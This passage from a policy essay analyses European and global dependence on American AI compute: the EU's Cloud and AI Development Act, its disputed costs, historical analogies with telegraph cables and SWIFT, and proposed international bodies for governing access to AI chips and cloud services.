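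French politicians had complained about British cables for years, and the censorship helped them argue for public money. France laid a cable from Indochina to the Chinese port of Amoy in 1901 and another from Brest to Dakar in 1905. Germany opened a cable to New York via the Azores in 1900, added a second in 1904, and built a Pacific network with the Netherlands. Between 1892 and 1908 Germany's share of the world's cables rose from about 2% to 7%, while Britain's fell from 66% to 56%.

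The censorship explains only part of this. The company that laid the first German cable to New York was founded in February 1899, eight months before the war. France's share hardly changed because others were laying cables too. American companies gained several percentage points for mostly commercial reasons, and the length of British cable still grew by more than 60%. Britain's share fell slowly because cables were expensive and its network reached nearly everywhere.

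On 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to use radio, which anyone could overhear, and the lines of neutral countries, some of which ran through Britain. In January 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States.

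Germany had protected itself against British censors but not against the British navy. A European company that runs its own data centre on Nvidia chips is in a similar position. No American cloud provider can close its account, but the US government can still block it from buying new chips.

### SWIFT and its rivals

SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012, reconnected most of them in 2016, and suspended some again in November 2018 when the United States restored its sanctions. Britain, France and Germany still wanted to trade with Iran, so in January 2019 they founded a company called INSTEX to match exports against imports so that no money had to cross the border. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. European firms could use it, but most feared losing their American business if they did.

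Russia began building its own bank messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, when some Western politicians proposed cutting it off from SWIFT over its annexation of Crimea. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, SWIFT cut off seven Russian banks at first. By then SPFS could carry messages inside Russia, but only about 50 foreign institutions had joined. By the end of 2023, about 160 had.

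China's payment system, CIPS, opened in 2015 and settles payments in yuan. Many of the banks that use it still send their instructions through SWIFT. China planned it mainly to make the yuan easier to use abroad, so its growth is not all a response to sanctions.

| | SWIFT | CIPS | SPFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | More than 11,000 | About 1,600 at the end of 2024 | About 550 at the end of 2023 |
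| Traffic | More than 50 million messages a day in 2024 | About 8.2 million payments in the whole of 2024 | No comparable figure |

The value of payments through CIPS rose from about 80 trillion yuan in 2021 to 175 trillion in 2024. But if roughly half of SWIFT's messages concern payments, SWIFT carries as many payment messages in eight hours as CIPS settled payments in all of 2024. This comparison slightly overstates SWIFT's lead, because one payment can need several messages.

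The cutoff changed Russia's behaviour far more than anyone else's. The yuan's share of payments for Russian exports rose from under 1% before the invasion to about a third by the end of 2023. Banks elsewhere mostly stayed on SWIFT because it lets them reach nearly all other banks. Western governments also made Russia's alternative, SPFS, riskier to use. In 2024 the European Union barred its banks outside Russia from connecting to SPFS, and the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining could expose them to sanctions.

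Compute lacks much of this protection. A hospital that moves its records to a French cloud loses some convenience, but it can still exchange files with a hospital on Microsoft's. The benefit of sharing a network is therefore smaller, and customers stay mostly because of the cost and quality of the substitute.

### Europe's measures of 2026

European cloud companies' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three American companies hold over 70%. In April 2026 the Commission awarded contracts worth up to €180 million for its own use to four European providers, choosing several to spread the risk, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Bidders had to meet a minimum level of sovereignty under a framework of 48 criteria, described in Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech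 sovereignty*.

National governments have also intervened over particular systems. Switzerland stopped plans to put its electronic identity service on Amazon's cloud. The Netherlands blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which helps run the system that Dutch citizens use to log in to public services. The Dutch government objected to any American parent company, and Biometric Update notes that it had not accused Kyndryl of misusing data.

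The much larger technological sovereignty package followed on 3 June. It contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and a second Chips Act, along with strategies for open-source software and energy. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories", the Commission's name for very large AI data centres. These are mostly targets for combined public and private spending. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, puts the EU's current data centre capacity at 12 gigawatts and says the Commission expects 32 to 60 in 2035.

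CADA would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. Public bodies would assess the risks of each activity and buy services at the level it needed.

| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of public uses | Can an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stay in the EU | 70% | Generally yes |
| 2 | No interference or remote shutdown by a non-EU state | 20% | Possibly, if it can prove this |
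| 3 | European ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff | 9% | Only if the Commission recognises its home country |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain | 1% | No |

Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports that the shares come from the Commission's discussions with only three public authorities. If they are right, American companies could still compete for up to 90% of public uses. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* reports that only 15 of the 120 points in a tender would serve purely to favour European suppliers. A public body could also keep its American provider if the alternatives cost disproportionately more.

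The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, nevertheless objects to excluding any company because of where it has its headquarters. It published this position on the day of the proposal in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026). The objection has some force at the top two levels, where a company's nationality can outweigh its technical safeguards. But those levels address the risk created by a foreign government's legal authority over the company, and better encryption would not stop an order to close an account.

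The Commission wants European providers to have 30% of the market by 2035. Its own most optimistic scenario reaches only 17%, Agence Europe reports. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law, and Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption.

Building more data centres in Europe will not reduce its use of American chips. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) expects the EU to import €47 billion to €83 billion of chips and servers between 2025 and 2030, at €3 billion to €4 billion per gigawatt. That cost per gigawatt looks much too low for AI. If half of a gigawatt's power went to H100s at about a kilowatt each, the 500,000 chips alone would cost $17 billion at their release price. The second Chips Act is meant to help, but the EU now depends almost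 entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, as Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) explains.

### What would it cost?

In October 2026 the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, estimated that CADA would cost €115 billion between 2027 and 2036. CCIA Europe paid for the study. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* compares this figure with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion.

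Most of ECIPE's total comes from moving and rewriting software. InfoCom's *Η Ευρώπη θέλει τεχνολογική απεξάρτηση* (2026), the fullest press account, puts this at €79.1 billion, higher cloud prices at €34 billion, and delays to digital projects at €1.9 billion. Private companies would bear about €80 billion of the total, but CADA as proposed would bind them only if the Commission extended the rules to sectors such as banking, energy and health. ECIPE assumed that the rules would eventually cover a quarter of the cloud services those sectors might use. Without the private companies' share, the total would be about €35 billion.

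ECIPE also assumed that 20% of the affected work would need level 3 or 4, twice the share the Commission expects for public bodies. Its estimates range from €35.6 billion if the EU applies the law narrowly to €233 billion if it applies the law broadly. Developpez's *Les Big Tech américains avertissent l'Europe* notes that ECIPE presents none of them as a forecast.

CCIA Europe's claim that the Commission ignored the cost of rewriting software is unfair. The impact assessment puts the cost of moving a medium-sized application at €200,000 and a large one at €500,000, and one of its examples is a database service whose engineers needed about 8,000 hours, including time to rewrite code. At €200,000 each, ECIPE's €79.1 billion would pay for moving about 395,000 applications. The two sides disagree mainly about how many applications will have to move.

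The Commission's own cost figures are unclear. Agence Europe, reading the same impact assessment, puts the total cost of moving public systems and setting up a shared public cloud at €820 million to €4.4 billion, so the €18 billion must include other costs. The Commission also leaves out most of what the rules might cost private companies, which is a serious gap if it intends to use its power to extend the rules to them.

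Against these costs, the Commission expects public authorities to save €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years. Much of that would come from buying cloud services jointly, with discounts that grow to between 20% and 40%. Governments could also get discounts by buying jointly from Microsoft, so these savings don't depend on sovereignty.

Neither side has put a price on the protection itself. TechCentral.ie quotes ECIPE's admission that it "does not monetise potential security, resilience or strategic-autonomy benefits", and the Commission calls these effects difficult to quantify. Suppose that a long cutoff would cost the EU 2% of a year's output, or about €360 billion, and that CADA would prevent the whole loss. Then the law would be worth its cost if the chance of a cutoff within the decade was above:

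18 ÷ 360 = 5% on the Commission's upper figure

115 ÷ 360 = 32% on ECIPE's central one

If CADA prevented only half the loss, which is more realistic for a law aimed at critical services, these figures would double to 10% and 64%. After June 2026, a 10% chance within ten years is easy to believe but a 64% chance is not, so the case for the law depends heavily on keeping it narrow.

In Cybernews' *US tech lobbies warn Europe*, Jurgita Misevičiūtė of Proton, a European provider that would gain from the law, says Europeans already pay American cloud companies well over €11.5 billion a year. She would rather spend the money on European technology. But those payments buy a working service, so they aren't a harm caused by dependence in the same sense as an outage would be. Redirecting the money would help Europe only to the extent that European providers used it to become better or cheaper.

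### Programmes elsewhere

India approved its IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget that Singh and Sengupta put at about $1.14 billion. That would buy about 33,500 H100 chips at their release price, but the budget also has to cover models in Indian languages and many other things. Singh and Sengupta conclude that India has made a start on data and computing power but is weaker in models and lacks a coordinated way to update and check them once they are in use. Saudi Arabia founded Humain in 2025 to build Arabic models and data centres, and the United Arab Emirates has invested in a sovereign cloud with Microsoft as a partner. Like India's, these programmes run mostly on American chips.

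China has gone furthest in replacing American hardware, because export controls left it little choice. It cannot yet offer other countries much, since Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's and Chinese customers want all of it. The US government has also discouraged foreign buyers. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans to install 3,000 of them, and her office withdrew the statement within a day.

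Chinese open-weight models are spreading much more easily than Chinese chips. For a bank in Frankfurt with its own machines, running such a model is the cheapest protection against an order like the one in June 2026. But the bank depends on a Chinese company for the next version and has to check for itself that the model is safe to use.

#### Shares of compute in 2031

Even large programmes may not lastingly raise a region's share of the world's AI capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the continent's future in AI, counts existing and announced data centres and projects that European AI capacity will grow about tenfold, from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Because other regions are building too, Europe's share of the world total would rise from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to just above 5%.

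| Region | Forecast share in 2031 |
|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% |
| China | About 15% |
| Europe | Just above 5% |
| Rest of the world | About 11% |

The forecast measures electrical power, which overstates China's share because its chips do less work per watt. It also assumes that developers will complete most of the projects they have announced. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil have together announced almost 24 gigawatts, and some of those projects will never open. For both reasons, the American share will probably be larger than forecast.

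Europe 2031 also describes a future in which Europe reaches a 15% share of computing power by attracting American companies and bargaining for more American chips. It argues that foreign governments would "think twice" about restricting a continent with that much compute. This is only partly convincing, because the share is based on where the machines are located, and American companies might run many of them.

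### What the June shutdown changed

The European Commission was working on its measures before Anthropic's models went offline. On 2 July, three weeks after the shutdown, *Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) described a wave of European and British measures as the United States showed that it could use an AI "kill switch", but the dates don't support the idea that one caused the other. The *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (European Commission, 2026) says the Commission asked for the research behind CADA in 2024. The Commission then consulted the public between April and July 2025, awarded the sovereign cloud contracts two months before the shutdown, and proposed the law nine days before it. The Indian, Saudi and Emirati programmes are older still.

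Some decisions followed the shutdown. On 30 July the Commission opened the competition to build AI gigafactories, which it hopes will attract €20 billion, about what the five hyperscalers spend in nine days. But it had announced the gigafactories in February 2025, so the shutdown probably affected the timing at most.

The November draft report by two members of the European Parliament is more likely to be an effect of the shutdown. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), one of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that Europe's critical systems run on other people's technology and that "someone else can switch it off". Their draft would make private companies in critical sectors assess which of their activities need a sovereign cloud. The duty would cover only those activities, according to techUK's *European Parliament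 CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Parliament has not yet adopted the change. If it does, ECIPE's assumption about private costs will look less far-fetched.

In September, after Anthropic had switched off some of the world's most advanced models in June, Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology itself to profit most from it, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*. She wanted European computing power for national security and specialised models for industry, although a European model of the same quality would be the obvious remedy for the cutoff. The Commission seems to have decided that a frontier model costs too much even after a cutoff. This fits the theory, since a higher risk justifies only those substitutes that a state can afford.

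### Wasted money, or something to lose

Sceptics say that alternatives are expensive and leave the buyer worse off. IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026) reports that European defence officials estimate European cloud and AI technology to be eight to ten years behind American systems. One official said that their forces would be less secure without the American technology. If an army gave up better software to avoid a cutoff that never came, it would have weakened itself for no benefit. ECIPE found that most services able to meet the top two levels are in France and Germany, so smaller EU countries could also pay more than larger ones.

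The other view is that alternatives make American restraint believable. A cutoff costs the supplier little if customers have nowhere else to go, because they will come back when it ends. Suppose American companies sell a country services worth 100 a year. With no alternative, a short cutoff might cost the companies 10. If the country had a substitute ready, half its customers might never return, and the companies would lose 50 every year. They would then lobby hard against a cutoff, which would give the US government a reason beyond goodwill to keep its promise not to impose one.

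Europe showed this kind of restraint towards Russia. When the EU cut Russian banks off from SWIFT in March 2022, it left Gazprombank connected because member states were still using it to pay for gas, and losing it would have hurt them more than losing any other Russian bank.

The same example shows why leaving American suppliers altogether would be a mistake. If the country had already moved all its business elsewhere, Washington could restrict the chips the country still needed without the companies losing any business. An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends that Europe make dependence mutual by supplying technology that its partners could not easily do without. ASML's machines already fit that description, but no sovereign cloud does. The brief also recommends that Europe stop treating European ownership as proof of security.

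On this reasoning, a government should buy enough spare capacity to keep essential services running and leave most ordinary work with whoever does it best. It should also test that capacity, for example by running a tax office on it for a week each year, because neither its own officials nor Washington will believe that an untested substitute works. Airbus is moving some important applications from Amazon's cloud to Scaleway, a French company, and the wider industry favours gradual change. Both are much closer to this approach than a general ban would be.

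The charge that alternatives divide allies is harder to answer, because CADA's upper levels would exclude Canadian and Japanese companies along with American ones. Canada and Japan face the same risk from Washington as Europe does, and the more partners share the cost of a substitute, the lower the risk needed to justify building it. CADA would let the Commission recognise other countries for level 3, and the Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and Britain before proposing the law. Early recognition would give Europe more suppliers and give the recognised countries a reason to build spare capacity that Europeans could also use.

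## Which body could govern compute, and by what right

If Europe, Canada and Japan shared spare computing capacity, some body would have to decide what each contributes and who may use it in a crisis. A compute reserve, a team of inspectors or a register of protected hospitals would also need a body to run it. The candidates range from a club of American allies to the United Nations. The bodies that could act fastest mostly have the weakest claim to represent the countries they would affect.

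### A test for global institutions

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, proposed a test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They use legitimacy in the normative sense. In their view, the consent of states is too weak a standard, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have no real choice. Worldwide democracy is too demanding, because nobody knows how to create it soon. They settle for the continuing consent of democratic states, together with:

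- **minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights;
- **comparative benefit:** it provides something valuable that states could not get without it;
- **integrity:** its conduct matches its own stated aims and procedures;
- **accountability:** people outside it can find out what it does, hold it to its standards and dispute whether those are the right standards;
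- **openness to revision:** critics can get its goals and rules changed.

Buchanan and Keohane treat moral acceptability, benefit and integrity as matters of degree, so an institution that does better on them has a stronger claim to govern.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already governs much of the world's compute, so a new body only has to improve on BIS. BIS provides a security benefit. Its integrity is harder to judge, because trade bargaining may have influenced its decisions on chip sales to China. It does worst on accountability and openness to revision. A Malaysian operator cannot vote out the officials who decide its licences, American law exempts most of their decisions from ordinary judicial review, and they issue some orders in private letters. A new body could do better on both without being very democratic.

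### Whose consent counts when companies own the chips

A government can agree to share its own uranium, but no government owns Google's chips. Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If an international body decided that Google should reserve 1% of its capacity for public services abroad, the reserve would be roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents.

Google would have no seat in this body and would not have agreed to anything. Its directors answer to shareholders, who would want payment for idle chips. Even if the directors agreed to cooperate, the US government could order Google to stop serving a particular country. The body would need both Google's cooperation and the US government's permission, even with the consent of 190 other governments.

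Some organisers have responded by including the companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a working lunch with the G7 leaders in June 2026. The following month the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, helped launch a commission of about 44 members in which presidents serve alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Executives know what their data centres can do, and a rule written without them might not work. Companies should therefore be able to argue their case and get reasons for a decision, but they should not have a vote, because a company that votes on who must share chips has a conflict of interest.

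Companies that resist their own government also risk losing its business. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The order concerns the government's own use of AI, but a company deciding whether to defend a foreign customer would surely take it into account.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

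In Fearon's terms, the companies sank few costs, since large companies already have auditors and board committees. They tied their hands only to the extent that a bad audit would embarrass them, and a company that chooses its own auditor can usually replace that auditor. Signing together may still help a little, because each company has less reason to fear losing customers to a rival by being cautious.

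The accord gives dependent states almost no protection. Its commitments cover how companies control their own systems, not who may buy or rent compute. Three of the five hyperscalers, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, were not among the six signatories. The signatories made their promises to the government that can order them to cut customers off.

An auditor's objection to a profitable product will test whether a company can hold itself to its commitments. If the company publishes the objection and delays the product, foreign governments will have some reason to take similar promises about access seriously.

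### The candidates

Six kinds of body either exist in some form or have been proposed in detail. The table shows what each could do about compute. Where a proposal doesn't specify voting rules, the table uses those of the institution it would copy.

| Body | Who decides | What it could decide about compute | How a decision reaches a company | If Washington refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition | Member governments, with the United States holding the most to offer | Where to build, and whose projects get quick approval | Each member's own law | The coalition loses its main member |
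| US-China arrangement | The two presidents and their officials | Limits on the largest training runs | Each government's orders to its own companies | Nothing remains |
| United Nations | 193 governments, with one vote each in the General Assembly | Criteria for fair access | Only through a member's own law | Others can adopt a text, but the US can veto a binding Security Council decision |
| China's world AI organisation | Member governments, without the United States | Investment in data centres and technology transfer | Contracts and members' own law | It continues, with few advanced chips |
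| Inspection agency and chip treaty | A board of member states, as at the IAEA | Which countries may import advanced chips | National regulators | The largest owner of chips stays outside |
| Standards body with trade refusal | Members, by consensus | Safety standards, and which countries fail them | National law and the threat of lost trade | Members can start alone, but can hardly refuse American services |

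#### An American-led coalition

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, calls for democracies to build AI infrastructure together so that authoritarian governments do not take the lead. It recommends that democracies approve one another's investments faster, adopt a common industrial policy for inputs such as critical minerals, conduct safety research together and share standards for reporting incidents.

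The argument rests on a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. In the United States, each year of delay costs the data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling electricity prices costs it $441 million. A typical project takes about 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

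Some partners have more influence than their share of chips suggests. American voters in both parties have turned against unlimited data centre construction, and Finland or Canada could offer sites that companies want. Washington would then have a commercial reason to consult them. But a coalition of democracies would have to exclude the Emirates, which rank first in the model, or admit that speed matters more than democracy. Including the Emirates while claiming to defend democratic values would be dishonest.

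President Trump may not want such a coalition anyway. On 20 November he said his government would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If that became policy, allies would lose the companies that run much of their capacity. Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its June summit, shows that Washington can attract partners, but not that it will share decisions with them.

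The coalition's members would benefit, and their elected governments could leave if it treated them badly, but countries outside it, such as Kenya, could do neither. Carnegie's measures would also not determine whose orders suppliers cut first in a shortage. A coalition could add a rule for this, though American companies would lobby against any that did not favour them.

#### Washington and Beijing

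The United States and China host 82% to 90% of the world's AI compute, depending on the estimate. Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls.

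Later that week Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for handling serious incidents. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using it.

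The November talks produced few firm commitments. Bessent said beforehand that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day without describing them. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, a condition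 that almost any arrangement would meet.

None of these agreements governs compute. The month's main decision about compute was the American rule on remote access, which Washington announced unilaterally days before the meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who did not expect summits to bring substantive change in relations.

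Only the American and Chinese governments can stop their companies from racing to train ever larger models, so a more serious arrangement between them would still be useful. In November 2024 they agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, which suggests that rivals can accept narrow limits when both fear the same accident.

The arrangement would do badly on accountability. If the two presidents set a maximum size for training runs and made chipmakers enforce it everywhere, an Indian developer would have to obey a limit that India had no part in setting. The limit might be wise, and India might have voted for it, but two governments cannot consent on behalf of the rest. They could reduce the problem by publishing the terms and letting other states challenge them, though hardly any terms exist yet.

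#### The United Nations

The UN has the opposite problem. All 193 members could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. A separate 40-member scientific panel presented its first report, but its chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would make their evidence look political.

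No UN body can allocate AI chips. The UN dialogue on AI governance has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and adoption, and Trump has since declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The United States can veto Security Council resolutions, so any decision on compute that binds it would need its agreement.

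The UN could still write the criteria for emergency access to a compute reserve, or choose members for a panel that reviews cutoffs. Both tasks depend more on wide acceptance than on control of hardware. Even if the US government refused to take part, other governments could adopt the criteria and apply them to chips under their control.

#### China's organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with headquarters probably in Shanghai. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, a commentary published soon afterwards in Perfil, puts the membership at 38. The Bengali version in Prothom Alo adds that the founding members all belong to China's Belt and Road Initiative and that the organisation will handle infrastructure investment and technology transfer.

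A poor country could gain a data centre and some engineers from this, and it might also prefer the terms. States must endorse the OECD's principles on AI to join the 46-member Global Partnership on AI, even if they had no say in writing them, according to the commentary, whose author helped take those principles to the G20 in 2019.

The benefit depends on what China can supply, which for now is models more than hardware. Members might also come to depend on Beijing instead of Washington. They could test the organisation's integrity by checking whether a member that votes against China keeps its funding. If the organisation helped a government hunt down dissidents, it would fail on minimal moral acceptability, however many countries had joined.

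### Nuclear-style inspection and a treaty on chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a body with much more power. Governments would first regulate their own developers, asking for notice before very large training runs and eventually for approval. An International AI Agency would then monitor whether national rules met common safeguards, and would also promote research and share benefits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. (He also proposes a joint American-allied project to train frontier models.)

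A company's national regulator would apply the decision to it. If a developer in Brazil refused a safety assessment, Brazilian officials could stop it from accumulating the chips it needed. If they did nothing, Brazil might lose its certificate, which would give other Brazilian companies a reason to complain.

Belfield argues that chips suit such a treaty even better than nuclear technology does. Each item on the nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A few governments could therefore enforce the treaty.

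The same concentration makes withholding chips an unfair sanction. The threat works on countries that buy them from foreign companies, but not on the United States, whose companies design most of them. To punish the United States, Taiwan would have to stop TSMC from shipping chips to American customers, but Taiwan relies on American military support. The United States could therefore break the rules and keep most of its supply, while Kenya could lose its entire supply over a badly drafted law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar weakness because it lets five states keep their nuclear weapons.

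A fairer version would give importers something to enforce against exporters. The agency could publish a finding whenever a supplier cut off a certified country without giving reasons, and that country could have a right to capacity from other members until the supply resumed. Every other customer would read the finding, even if the United States ignored it.

American policy has also moved away from Belfield's starting point. In 2024 he could cite a presidential order that required reporting on the largest training runs. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access, and rules out compulsory licensing. An international agency cannot easily harmonise rules that its most important member does not have. Belfield expected the institutions to take years or decades to build, so a change of president need not end the plan,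 but it would be unwise to count on having the agency soon.

### Refusing trade with countries that fall short

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and others, suggests a lighter design in which an organisation would certify countries rather than companies. Members would not import AI goods from uncertified countries or export specialised chips to them.

In a December essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) argues that governments could set up a similar body within months. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration, without a treaty. Its assessors check whether a country's laws and regulators meet the standards, but do not inspect banks. The FATF publicly lists countries that fail, and banks then avoid those countries. Its membership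 has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its rules.

An AI version might tell members to ban models that pose serious biological risks, to require outside safety evaluations, and to allow AI systems to design their successors only under strict supervision. It would get information from computing providers and AI developers. Members could refuse to sell chips, cloud services or models to a country that failed to meet these requirements. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

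Trager thinks compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. But it is much harder to see whether officials enforce a law than whether it exists, and data from compute providers would help only if the providers reported honestly. He does not claim that the scheme would catch every violation. Its main advantage is that companies and governments need not admit foreign inspectors, which removes the objection most likely to keep the United States and China from joining.

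The sanction would work far better on small countries than on large ones. If the United States failed to meet the standards, a European government that refused to trade AI with it would lose the American cloud services its hospitals use. Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do, but those partners could not easily carry out the threat meant to persuade the two countries.

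FATF's record also raises a problem of justice. According to Trager, banks often stop doing business in blacklisted countries altogether, and a place on the milder "grey list" raises costs and discourages investment. He offers this as proof that the lists work, but shopkeepers who have never laundered money pay the higher costs too. If cloud companies behaved like the banks, a clinic could lose its diagnostic system because the country's parliament had not passed a law on model testing. The AI body should therefore exempt hospitals and other essential services from any refusal to trade, as long as they only run existing models.

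About 160 jurisdictions follow FATF standards without being members. Many belong to regional groups that can make suggestions, but the 40 members make the decisions. By Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, an AI body that copied this arrangement would have a good claim to govern its members but a weak claim to govern anyone else.

### What middle powers could do without permission

Countries without frontier AI developers can still set conditions on access to their customers. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept safety tests before release and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want a common programme ready for the AI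 summit in Geneva in June 2027.

A cloud company would be more likely to accept the conditions if many countries set them together. Suppose the conditions cost the company $2 billion a year, and it makes $300 million a year in Brazil. It would leave if Brazil acted alone, but if ten such markets set the same conditions, it would lose $3 billion a year by leaving and would do better to comply.

LaForge and Orr focus on safety, but the method could also protect access. Governments could require a provider to give notice before ending a service, keep some local capacity in reserve, and train a local partner to run its software before any dispute arises.

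The right to set such conditions is also the easiest to defend. Every government already decides what companies may sell on its territory, so the group would not need consent from Washington or the companies. Outsiders could ignore its rules by staying out of its markets. Washington could still retaliate with tariffs or slower chip licences, and the group might split under that pressure because each member depends on American chips.

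The members could also pool money for research and computing, an idea that The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) supports. Pooling money would give them some capacity to fall back on, but they would still need American chips.

### The Global South's claim, and the cost of a large table

Poorer countries have heard before that a few advanced states will write the rules and others may join later. Lagardien (2026), in *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*, recalls that twenty European countries founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, when Europeans ruled much of the world. That history explains why a promise of later membership persuades so few people in Africa or Asia. Lagardien sees China's talk of multilateralism as an opportunity to do things differently, but he gives Xi's statements a good deal of credit, considering that the Chinese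 government also designed its organisation before inviting others.

Countries have a claim to a voice for present-day reasons as well as historical ones. A country whose tax office runs on American compute can lose the service because of a decision made abroad, and its officials know better than anyone in Washington which systems must keep running. Their priorities may also differ. In the consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to put building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A body made up of rich countries and safety researchers would probably produce good rules for testing models but do little about who gets to run them.

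The usual objection to large bodies is that they are too slow. The two sessions of the UN dialogue are ten months apart, and the world's rated compute will more than double in that time if it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. FATF, by contrast, adopted new rules on terrorist finance within weeks of the attacks of September 2001. A small group can also keep secrets, and it has fewer members who might block a decision until they get a favour in return.

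This argument is strong for emergencies but weak for everything else. Governments could divide the work of governing compute as the IAEA does for its fuel bank. A wide membership would define what counts as an essential service or a valid emergency, and a small office would apply the definitions.

The work will probably be divided among several bodies. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted overlapping institutions because the problems and interests are too varied for a single institution. Powerful states could then take each issue to whichever body suits them. The middle powers could make this harder by writing the UN's criteria into their own conditions for cloud companies. A provider that wanted to sell in Brazil, for example, would then have to accept a definition of "hospital" that Kenya had helped to write, even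 if the United States had not voted for it.
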